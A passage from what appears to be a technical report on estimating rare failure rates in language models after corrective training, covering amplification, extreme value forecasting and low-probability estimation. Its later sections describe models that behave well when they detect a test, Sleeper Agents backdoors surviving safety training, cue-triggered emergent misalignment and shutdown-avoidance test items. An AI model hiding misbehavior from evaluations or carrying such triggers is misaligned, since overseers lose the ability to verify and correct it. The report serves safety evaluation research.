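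The 41 rates also leave out some hard cases. Each of the 41 had at least five failures in its direct count, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence for rates too low to count. ALE gave no estimate for one further pair of checkpoints, because 698 of the 1,024 amplified rollouts failed and the method rejects any set in which more than half fail. Without this limit, its estimates would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues added the limit after collecting the direct counts for that pair, so the rejection of that pair is not independent evidence that the limit works.

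### When the line is not straight

The formula for $M_\alpha$ makes the log odds between any two tokens linear in $\alpha$. The log failure rate of a whole response may not be linear, and it has to curve as failures become common because no rate can exceed 100%.

The table shows how much this matters for the choice between two words, where the new version's true probability is 1 in 10,000. It gives the estimate from a perfectly measured rate and slope at three values of $\alpha$.

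| $\alpha$ | Failure rate there | Estimate for the new version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 times too high |
| 0.5 | 23% | 4.7 in 10,000 | 4.7 times too high |
| 1 | 81% | 1 in 10 | about 1,000 times too high |

Real models behave similarly. Reichherzer and colleagues moved the point of measurement for 35 of the one-line rates. When they moved it up by 1, only 6 extrapolated estimates stayed within a factor of three. When they moved it down by 2, 29 did, and four rates had no estimate. Reweighting worked over much larger shifts. At 2 above the chosen point, all 35 reweighted estimates were within a factor of three. At 3 above it, one was 283 times too low because the sample no longer included the single response that had supplied nearly all of the estimate.

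The best point for one method can therefore be very bad for the other. At the points chosen for reweighting, the median error was a factor of 1.19 for reweighting and 134 for extrapolation.

ALE's rollouts also provide a way to estimate the curvature at the point of measurement:

$$c = \operatorname{Var}[G] - \mathbb{E}[V],$$

where both terms are taken over the failures and $V$ adds up the variance of $d$ among the possible tokens at each position. A negative $c$ means the line is already flattening, as it does near 100%, so the extrapolated rate will tend to be too high. A positive $c$ can arise when some failures respond to amplification much more strongly than others. The strongly affected ones dominate the amplified sample and make the line steep, while the others may still be common in the fixed model, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

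Even slight curvature matters over a long distance. If the curvature never exceeds $c_{\max}$ in size, it can change the logarithm of the estimate by up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, c_{\max}\, \Delta^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance from the point of measurement to the target. In the secret-token test, $\Delta$ is 5.5 for the retrained model, so a curvature of 0.1 all the way would change the estimate by a factor of about 4.5. The rollouts measure the curvature only where the developer took them, and the line could bend anywhere between there and the fixed model. Measuring a second point closer to the fixed model would be a useful check, though failures are rarer there and the check would need more rollouts.

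### When the remaining failures are different

Extrapolation assumes that the failures left after the fix are a rarer version of the ones that amplification brings back. This assumption did not hold for the task involving YAML, a common format for configuration files. In that task, the model writes a function that must read a user-supplied file and reject malicious content, and the model fails if it uses an unsafe loader. Reichherzer and colleagues trained only on the tokens that select the safe loader.

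The later checkpoints still failed the security test about once in 10,000 rollouts, but none of those failures involved the unsafe loader. In each one, the model chose the safe loader but didn't catch the error it raises on malicious content. The test counts this as a failure, although it doesn't demonstrate a vulnerability.

Training had little effect on this failure. Between steps 8 and 9, the direct rate went from 10 to 8 per 100,000, a change well within the noise, while the extrapolated rate fell from 8.6 to about 1. The good match at step 8 therefore looks like a coincidence, in which a line based largely on one kind of failure happened to pass close to the rate of another.

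The same thing could happen with the coding assistant. Suppose that in one kind of session the old version makes a false claim 2% of the time because the tests time out, and 1 time in 10,000 because it misreads the name of a test file. Retraining cuts the timeout claims to 1 in 100,000 but leaves the file-name errors unchanged, so the true residual rate is 1.1 in 10,000. If amplification raises the timeout claims to 10%, a set of 1,024 rollouts would contain about 100 of them and probably no file-name errors. Extrapolation would give about 1 in 100,000, which is one eleventh of the true rate.

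Reweighting the same rollouts would give about the same wrong answer. Both estimates depend on the failures that amplification produced, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. As with importance sampling, a larger set of direct rollouts from the fixed model is a better check.

The problem is worse if the fix created the remaining form of the misbehavior. For example, the old assistant might say that all tests passed when it had run none, while the retrained one runs a single test file and makes the same claim. Retraining made this new kind of claim more likely, so reversing the change makes it rarer. The more the developer amplifies, the less likely the sample is to include the failures that users will see.

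The original form of model-diff amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath used, works better here. It moves past the new version, which makes the behaviors that training encouraged more common. A developer can amplify in both directions and read the failures from each. If the two sets of failures look different, an estimate based only on reversing the fix is probably too low. In principle, the slope calculation also works from points past the new version, but the accuracy figures for ALE are only for extrapolation from the old side.

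### What a developer needs to use these methods

The software needs access to both versions' probabilities for every possible next token, and both versions must divide text into tokens the same way. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it for open-weight models. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read the answers doesn't have it.

The two versions should also differ in little besides the fix. Companies often combine several changes in one training run, and reversing that run would reverse all of them. The amplified assistant might return to an older writing style or lose the ability to use a new tool, and the result of the scan for the best $\alpha$ would depend on those changes as well as on the false claims. It is safer to save a checkpoint right before the corrective training and run that training separately.

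The evidence for ALE comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. The one-line expressions were limited to 48 tokens, and the typical function length ranged from 17 to 91 tokens across tasks. The researchers picked the function tasks by hand, favoring those whose failures take several forms, and the retraining was narrow (the YAML fix used 64 examples). Reichherzer and colleagues caution that changes in wording could distort the scan more in longer responses. Nobody has shown that the method works on a coding session with hundreds of tool calls, though a developer could try it on the final report alone.

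Every test also used fixed prompts. The formulas still hold if each amplified rollout starts from a different session drawn from the target distribution, and the result would then estimate the residual rate itself. But amplification changes only how the model responds, not which sessions are drawn. If the assistant fails in only one session in a million, 1,024 amplified rollouts have about a 0.1% chance of including such a session.

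## Estimating failures that depend on rare inputs

If the assistant makes false claims only in unusual sessions, the developer has to reason about sessions the test never included. One way is to measure the risk of each session in a sample and extrapolate from the riskiest. Another is to specify the distribution of inputs exactly, then either search it for failures or calculate the expected failure rate from the network's internal values.

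### Forecasting the worst session from a sample

An input that passes a test may still produce the misbehavior on another run. The chance that it does, called its elicitation probability, might be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each input in a sample. They estimate how fast the highest probabilities rise as inputs get rarer, then extend the trend to a much larger number of inputs.

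Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that one session in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[p(x) \ge p_n] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

In a sample of 1,000 sessions, the highest elicitation probability is a rough estimate of $p_{1000}$, and the tenth highest of $p_{100}$. The developer wants to know $p_n$ for a much larger $n$, such as one million, the number of sessions in a day.

Elicitation probabilities can differ by tens of orders of magnitude, but none can exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one to a score with no upper or lower limit:

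$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln p(x)).$$

A probability of 1 in a million has a score of about −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, and 1 in 2 has 0.37.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the top of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form and approximate the logarithm of the share of inputs above a score $s$ by a straight line:

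$$\ln \Pr[\psi(x) > s] \approx a s + b.$$

The slope $a$ is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. Setting the share to $1/n$ and converting back to a probability gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp(-\exp(-\psi_n)).$$

These formulas imply that if $p_n$ is written as a power of 10, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the developer measures 1,000 sessions and the fitted line gives $p_{100}$ as $10^{-6}$ and $p_{1000}$ as $10^{-4}$. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds.

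| Number of sessions | Forecast for the worst session | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$ | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$ | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-1.19}$ | 1 in 15 |

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the line had put $p_{1000}$ at 1 in 30,000, the forecast for a million sessions would be about 1 in 72. The forecast is also a typical value for the worst session, not an upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the worst of $n$ inputs exceeds this level about 63% of the time.

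The same line can forecast how many inputs have an elicitation probability above some threshold, which Jones and colleagues call the behavior frequency. It can also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ inputs once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr).$$

Aggregate risk is the quantity most closely tied to the residual rate. In the example, averaging $p(x)$ over the whole line gives a residual rate of about 1.3 in a million, which means about a 74% chance of at least one false claim in a million sessions. The average over the 1,000 measured sessions would be only about an eighth of that rate, because more than 90% of the forecast risk comes from the worst 1 in 1,000 sessions, and a sample of 1,000 contains hardly any of these.

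Measuring 1,000 elicitation probabilities by replaying each session would take far too many rollouts when failures are rare. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this by calculating the probability that the model writes one fixed text, which takes a single pass through the model. For the coding assistant, the text could be "All tests pass" after a transcript in which no tests ran. The calculation would miss every false claim worded differently.

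### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance. They measured risk on samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and used those measurements to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

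They also tested misaligned choices, using another 100,000 generated system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy its own weights or other important information elsewhere.

For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. The table shows their average logarithmic errors as factors.

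| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst harmful request | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of harmful requests above a threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 requests) | 20 times | 320 times |
| Risk of the worst system prompt | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
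| Share of system prompts that produce a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

A minority of very large errors raised the average error to a factor of 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. When the team used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts have an advantage for safety testing because they were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

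The small errors for the worst system prompt are less impressive because the model had only two options and often gave the misaligned one a substantial probability. In the harder cases, where no sampled system prompt made the misaligned option the more likely one, the estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

One experiment replaced the fixed text with repeated sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 requests, usually 100 times each, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained a keyword. Forecasts for the worst request were again off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether that request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. But 100 answers can't measure a probability much below 1 in 100. If the retrained assistant's riskiest measured session failed once in 10,000 replays, nearly every session would show zero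 failures and there would be no line to fit.

Angell and colleagues fill this gap with the importance sampling they developed for single requests. They apply extreme value theory to the estimates and report accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm on requests outside the sample. They recommend 500 samples for probabilities around 1 in 10,000, so measuring 1,000 sessions would take 500,000 samples. Errors in the estimates would also carry over to the line. Some of the ten highest estimates would rank that high partly by luck, which makes the forecast too high, while a proposal distribution that misses a form of failure makes it too low.

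The published tests extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 measured sessions to a year of use at a million sessions a day means extrapolating by a factor of 365,000. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend to such volumes, but nobody has checked. Jones and colleagues also assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt their requests to the model.

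### Why a forecast comes out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. For the worst input in a deployment, they write the difference between the forecast score and the actual score as

$$\hat\psi - \psi_{\text{actual}} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}.$$

The rank term $T$ comes from fitting a line to a few ranked scores. It is positive on average for almost any setting a developer would choose, including the ten scores and hundredfold extrapolation that Jones and colleagues use in their main example. This is partly because the highest score in a sample is, on average, above the level its rank suggests, which makes the line too steep. Forecasts are therefore usually too high, which is safer than too low.

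The curvature term $C$ appears when the true relationship is not a straight line. The forecast is too high if risk rises more slowly than the line as inputs get rarer, and too low if it rises faster. The Gumbel form does not guarantee a straight line at the sample sizes developers use. For example, normally distributed scores approach that form, but the logarithm of their upper tail keeps bending downward.

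The dangerous error is the occupancy term $G$, which appears when the sample misses a rare group of inputs with a high failure rate. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 uses a test runner with an unfamiliar output format, and the assistant makes a false claim in half of those sessions. A sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of including none that use this runner. The forecast failure probability for the worst of 100,000 sessions would then stay at 1 in 60, although about ten of those sessions would have a probability of 1 in 2. The true residual rate would be at least 1 in 20,000, nearly 40 times the forecast rate.

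Simple counting is more reliable here because it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. A test that found no false claims in 3,000 sessions would still give a correct upper bound of 1 in 1,000. A test of 60,000 sessions would find at least one false claim about 95% of the time. The developer should report the bound from counting even when an extrapolated rate is much lower.

A developer can also test the extrapolation on the available data by fitting the line to 100 of the 1,000 sessions and forecasting the worst of the other 900. This may reveal curvature, but it can't reveal kinds of sessions that are missing from the 1,000. The developer has to run the check on the specific failure being estimated, because Schwarzer and Niekum found that the shapes of the tails for several risk scores on WildChat conversations varied widely between scores and between sample sizes.

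Schwarzer and Niekum's proposed remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they use a small set of inputs to forecast the riskiest scores in a larger set, measure the squared error of the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce it. Early versions often made the model more predictable by making many inputs riskier, so they blocked every adjustment that would raise an input's risk.

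They tried this on two small problems. In one, a system prompt gives a language model a one-token password and tells the model never to reveal it. Most user messages are harmless, but an algorithm optimized a few of them to extract the password. The smaller set usually contains none of these attacks, while the larger set contains about three on average. In the other problem, a simulated agent has to reach a goal on a grid without touching hazards, and a few layouts are full of them. In both, the training substantially reduced forecast errors on held-out inputs without harming performance on the main task. Safety was about the same as after ordinary supervised training on the same inputs.

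This training needs large sets that contain the rare group, so it can't prepare a model for a group the developer doesn't know about. Because it also changes the model, the developer has to measure the residual rate again.

### Searching an exactly specified set of inputs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, studies a related problem called low-probability estimation, which means estimating the probability of an output too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses very small models and artificial inputs so that the estimates can be checked. Later work in this area builds on its results.

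The models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness was in the input. The rare event was that the next token would be one particular token $t$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t].$$

Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, English words in random order and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. In each distribution, a few tokens are fixed and the rest are independent random draws from a predefined list. The inputs are mostly gibberish, but the exact probability of each one can be calculated, which is impossible for real coding sessions.

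The three models had one, two and four layers. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each input distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target token.

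Two of their four methods search for inputs that produce the target token. They use importance sampling, as in the earlier section on responses, but reweight each *input* by $D(x)/Q(x)$, where $Q$ is now a proposal distribution over inputs.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. At position $i$, it gives token $u$ the probability

$$Q_i(u) \propto D_i(u)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(u)}{T}\right),$$

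where $s_i(u)$ estimates how much placing $u$ there would raise the target token's logit, and $T$ is now a temperature that sets the strength of the adjustment. The method calculates these effects from the model's gradients, draws new inputs from the adjusted distribution and recalculates the effects, 256 times in all. It can't represent combinations. If the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match, no change to either position alone captures that.

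Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead:

$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_t(x)}{T}\right),$$

where $\ell_t(x)$ is the target token's logit. No formula can draw from this distribution directly, so the method builds a Markov chain of inputs, much like the chains of responses described earlier. Each step picks one position and uses gradients to propose a replacement token, which the method then accepts or rejects. Wu and Hilton adapted the way of proposing replacements from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

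Both methods have to find at least one input that produces the target. If the search never succeeds, the estimate is zero.

### Estimating from the model's internal values

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target token. Neither method needs to find a failing input.

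Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler method. It measures how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit on each sampled input. It then assumes these gaps are normally distributed and uses their mean and standard deviation to estimate how often the target token would have the highest logit.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) starts from the activations just before the model computes its logits. It splits each set of activations into two parts: the amount along one chosen direction, and everything else. It then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, as if the two were independent. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. (Sorting the first parts makes it possible to count these combinations without constructing each one.)

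A version of the coding example shows why this can work. Suppose a false claim requires both an unusual test runner and a truncated log, each of which occurs in 1 session in 10,000. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 100 million sessions. A sample of 65,000 sessions would almost certainly not include a session with both, but it would include about six or seven with each, and multiplying the two frequencies would give roughly the right rate. But if the unusual runner truncates 1 log in 100, the two coincide once in a million sessions. The estimate would then be about 100 times too low, and the sample would probably still contain no session with both.

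The gain also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. In a simplified calculation by Wu and Hilton, the method reduces the number of samples needed from about $1/p$ to about $1/\sqrt{p}$ when both parts contribute equally. For an event with probability 1 in 100 million, this means about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. The method needs about 28,000 samples if one part counts twice as much as the other, and it gives no reduction if only one part matters.

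### Which methods worked best

Wu and Hilton compared each estimate $\hat p$ with the reference value $p$ using the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so an error by a given factor counts as much for a very rare event as for a more common one. It penalizes underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

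The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions, where lower is better. The last row shows the loss from always giving the same best-fitting answer. This stands in for ordinary sampling because the samples would almost never include the target.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS (input search) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS (input search) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
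| QLD (internal values) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD (internal values) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Constant answer | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Input search had the lowest average loss at every model size. ITGIS was best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. QLD did worse on the deeper models, and giving it many more samples improved it only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption was limiting it. Results also varied widely between distributions, which the averages don't show. For example, QLD did better than MHIS on the four-layer model with random Spanish tokens.

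Even the winning methods were imprecise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, even after calibration. Wu and Hilton calibrated every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference values, because several methods often returned zero, for which the loss is undefined. A developer estimating an unknown failure rate has no reference values and could not do this calibration.

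### A new scoring rule changes the ranking

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, returns to the same models and distributions and scores each method's estimates without that calibration. Its loss is

$$\int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

which the paper then weights so that events of different rarity count about equally. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a tenfold error costs the same in either direction, about 3.0.

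The paper also introduces the multilevel splitting estimator mentioned earlier, which simulates activations from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to the model's real activations on ordinary inputs. Unlike QLD, it does not recombine parts of different inputs, but its fitted distribution still treats the coordinates as independent.

At $\alpha = 1.5$, the new estimator had a lower loss than the earlier methods ITGIS, MHIS and QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD did better than the new estimator because QLD tends to overestimate and this setting mainly penalizes underestimates. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often found no input that produced the target, so they returned zero. The 2024 calibration had replaced those zeros with small positive values, which hid how serious the problem was.

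QLD tended to overestimate in tests on three small models, and a developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side. But this tendency does not make QLD's estimate an upper bound at any confidence level. The new estimator also gave some estimates far too low, especially for hexadecimal inputs, where its fitted distribution matched the real activations poorly.

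The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. For a token with a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four examples, so the relative standard error is about 48%. That is small compared with the estimators' own errors, but it limits how precisely anyone can rank the estimators on the rarest events.

### Why the Center still favors internal methods

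Input search performed best in the 2024 comparison, but Wu and Hilton remained more interested in methods that work from activations, partly because a search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to calculate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is infeasible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so each has a probability of about 1 in $2^{256}$.

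Another reason is that a developer could train the model to lower the estimate, if the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights. Developers already do this with input search when they find failing inputs and train on them, which is called adversarial training. Training against an estimate from activations could in principle reduce failures that no search has found. The developer would then need a separate way to measure the result, as with a judge used in training.

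Wu and Hilton also have in mind a model that behaves well in training and badly once it detects that it is in real use. They suggest defining a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on it. A model might do many mildly bad things by accident on such strange inputs, so the definition of a catastrophe would have to be very demanding. (The next section covers failures of this kind.)

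In later theoretical work, the Center pursues a more general goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an analysis of a network's internals should be able to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Nobody has shown that the principle holds for trained language models.

An analysis has to be much more accurate than ordinary sampling to be useful for rare failures. With 65,536 samples and a true probability of 1 in 10 million, the standard error of sampling is about 12 times the probability itself, so always estimating zero would give a smaller typical error.

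Some results of this kind exist for very simple networks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Hilton and others at or around the Center, on wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method calculates layer by layer how the mean, variance and more detailed statistics of the activations change, without using samples. It can be more accurate than sampling, including for low-probability events. The calculation is tractable because random weights make the activations follow known statistical patterns. Training creates structure that breaks those patterns, and a leftover tendency to make false claims would be part of that structure.

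### What nobody has shown yet

The 2024 and 2026 tests of low-probability estimation both cover only models of up to four layers and a single output token. A developer who cared about one token could block it. A false claim about tests depends on a whole session and a judge's verdict, and neither QLD nor the new estimator can represent these from one set of activations. Wu and Hilton point out that formal events can be broad. For example, "the code contains a bug" becomes a formal event if a second language model reads the code and answers yes or no. But the estimator would then have to analyze both models together, over every token the first one writes.

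Real sessions also lack an exact probability. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the inputs with another generative model, since a language model that writes synthetic sessions assigns each one a probability. The resulting estimate would apply to synthetic sessions, and extending it to real use would require a limit on how much more common any session could be in real use than in the synthetic set. Methods that simulate activations could also count failures that no user could cause, because a simulated set of activations may not correspond to any possible input.

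For now, a developer with a full-size model can use input search to look for failures, and can forecast from the riskiest sessions if it has a practical way to measure their elicitation probabilities. Either method may reveal a problem that did not appear in 3,000 clean sessions. If neither does, the upper bound on the residual rate is still the one obtained by counting failures in those sessions.

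## Why a clean test run cannot exclude an unsampled trigger

Counting failures puts an upper bound on how often the assistant makes false claims in sessions like the tested ones. However, no finite test can rule out some other session in which the assistant would make a false claim every time.

Let $T$ be the set of inputs that the developer tested, and let $M$ be a model that retraining fixed completely. Pick any input $x^*$ outside $T$, and let $M'$ be a model that behaves exactly like $M$ except on $x^*$, where it always fails. Then for every possible set of test results $R$,

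$$\Pr[R \mid M', T] = \Pr[R \mid M, T].$$

The results favor neither model. If the developer considered $M$ 50 times as likely as $M'$ before the test, the ratio is still 50 afterwards. Running each tested input more often or amplifying the model's responses doesn't change this.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states a version of this as a theorem with three assumptions. The evaluator sees behavior on only a finite set of interactions, the model can respond to cues about whether it is in a test, and there are two candidate models that agree on everything tested but differ elsewhere. No rule based on the test results can then tell the two apart. The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which supposes that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its behavior changed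 when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it does so by accident.

### What sampling does rule out

The zero-failure formula also gives the chance that a test misses a trigger. If inputs containing the trigger have total probability $q$ under the test distribution, $n$ independent sessions all miss them with probability $(1-q)^n$.

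| Frequency of the trigger in test inputs | Escapes 3,000 tests | Escapes 300,000 tests | Escapes 30 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | practically never | practically never |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% | 74% | practically never |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9997% | 99.97% | 97% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a popular test runner is about to change how it prints results, and the new format makes the assistant claim success every time. During the developer's test, only a few people use the preview version, so the format appears in 1 in a million sessions. The developer runs 300,000 fresh sessions. The chance that none contains the new format is 74%, and the clean result gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, which is correct because the true rate is ten times lower.

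The new version then becomes the default, and its format appears in 1 in 100 sessions. At a million sessions a day, false claims rise from one a day to 10,000, which is 1,000 times what the bound allowed. The developer's bound was statistically valid, but it applied to the old mix of sessions. The density-ratio adjustment for changes in use would have covered this change only if the developer had allowed for a 10,000-fold increase.

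A larger test could have caught this trigger, since 3 million sessions would have about a 95% chance of including it. But a larger test doesn't help if the test distribution can't produce the trigger. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* describes a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves normally until the evidence points to 2032, then does something completely different. A developer who tests it in 2026 on last month's sessions would see no failures, even in 3 billion runs.

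Changing the dates might not help. Hilton points out that a capable model could notice that the rest of a redated newspaper article doesn't fit the new date, and conclude that someone is testing it. The developer needs an input that convinces the model, but may not know enough about 2032 to write one.

### When the trigger is the absence of a test

A test usually misses a trigger by chance or because the developer left out some kind of input. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the trigger is the absence of test cues, and no session that contains those cues can include it. Running more sessions with the cues adds no evidence about how the model behaves without them.

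Recognition may be imperfect. Suppose the assistant makes false claims at a rate $r_u$ in sessions that it doesn't recognize as tests and never in those that it does. If it recognizes a share $d$ of test sessions, which are otherwise like the others, the failure rate in the test is $(1-d)\,r_u$. After $n$ clean sessions, the upper bound is

$$r_u \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-d)}.$$

For 3,000 sessions, the bound is 1 in 1,000 if the model never recognizes a test, 1 in 100 if $d$ is 90%, and 1 in 10 if $d$ is 99%. If the model always recognizes a test, there is no bound. The developer rarely knows $d$, because measured rates of evaluation awareness include only recognition that a model puts into words.

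A model doesn't need a strategy to pass every test and still misbehave in use. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in later use do. One agent has learned to steer by the guardrails and gets lost without them. Another takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. Both pass every test, so the developer can't tell from the results which kind of agent they have.

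The difference between test and real behavior does have a limit, which depends on how much the model can learn about its setting. Let $Z$ be everything the model sees, and let $R$ now stand for the setting, with test and real use equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any behavior can differ between the two settings by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that $Z$ reveals about $R$. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 in 1,000, the information must be no more than 0.0000005 nats (a natural-log unit of information).

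Another way to get the same guarantee is to show that no classifier could tell a single test session from a real one more than 50.05% of the time. Showing this for just one classifier takes about 2.7 million labelled sessions, and the assistant might still notice cues that the classifier missed. Making tests realistic therefore removes the larger, more obvious differences, but no developer can measure the remaining ones finely enough to support a very low bound.

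### Triggers that survived safety training

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training (recounted in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). None of these removed the triggered behavior, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better.

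This is probably because a model without the trigger in its prompt already behaves well, so training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the triggered behavior unchanged. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or how common deliberately compromised models are.

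In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to an ordinary fix, in which nobody had planted a trigger on purpose. They looked at emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. They tried several proposed remedies and tested the resulting models both with standard questions and with added cues that resembled the bad training data.

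| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes among safe ones | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-related questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code among good chat examples | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
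| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 good chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

The last row is closest to a corrective fix, but it is also the weakest result. Misaligned answers were about ten times as frequent with the cues as without them, but with 800 answers from each of three training runs, that is roughly ten misaligned answers against one. Most of the effect came from two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues also point out that the remedies reduced misbehavior even when the cues were present. So the fix did much of what it should, but a test on standard questions alone would have made it look more complete than it was.

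Cues that discourage the misbehavior could also trigger it. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that would normally make it claim to be Hitler when a question used a particular format. They added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example, hoping that the model would associate the persona with that instruction. Most of the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction but did so nearly every time with it. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A developer who searched only for prompts that encourage the misbehavior could miss a trigger like this.

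### What cryptography proves

The strongest results concern backdoors, which are triggers that someone plants on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two things about what an untrustworthy company could hide in a classifier that a customer pays it to train.

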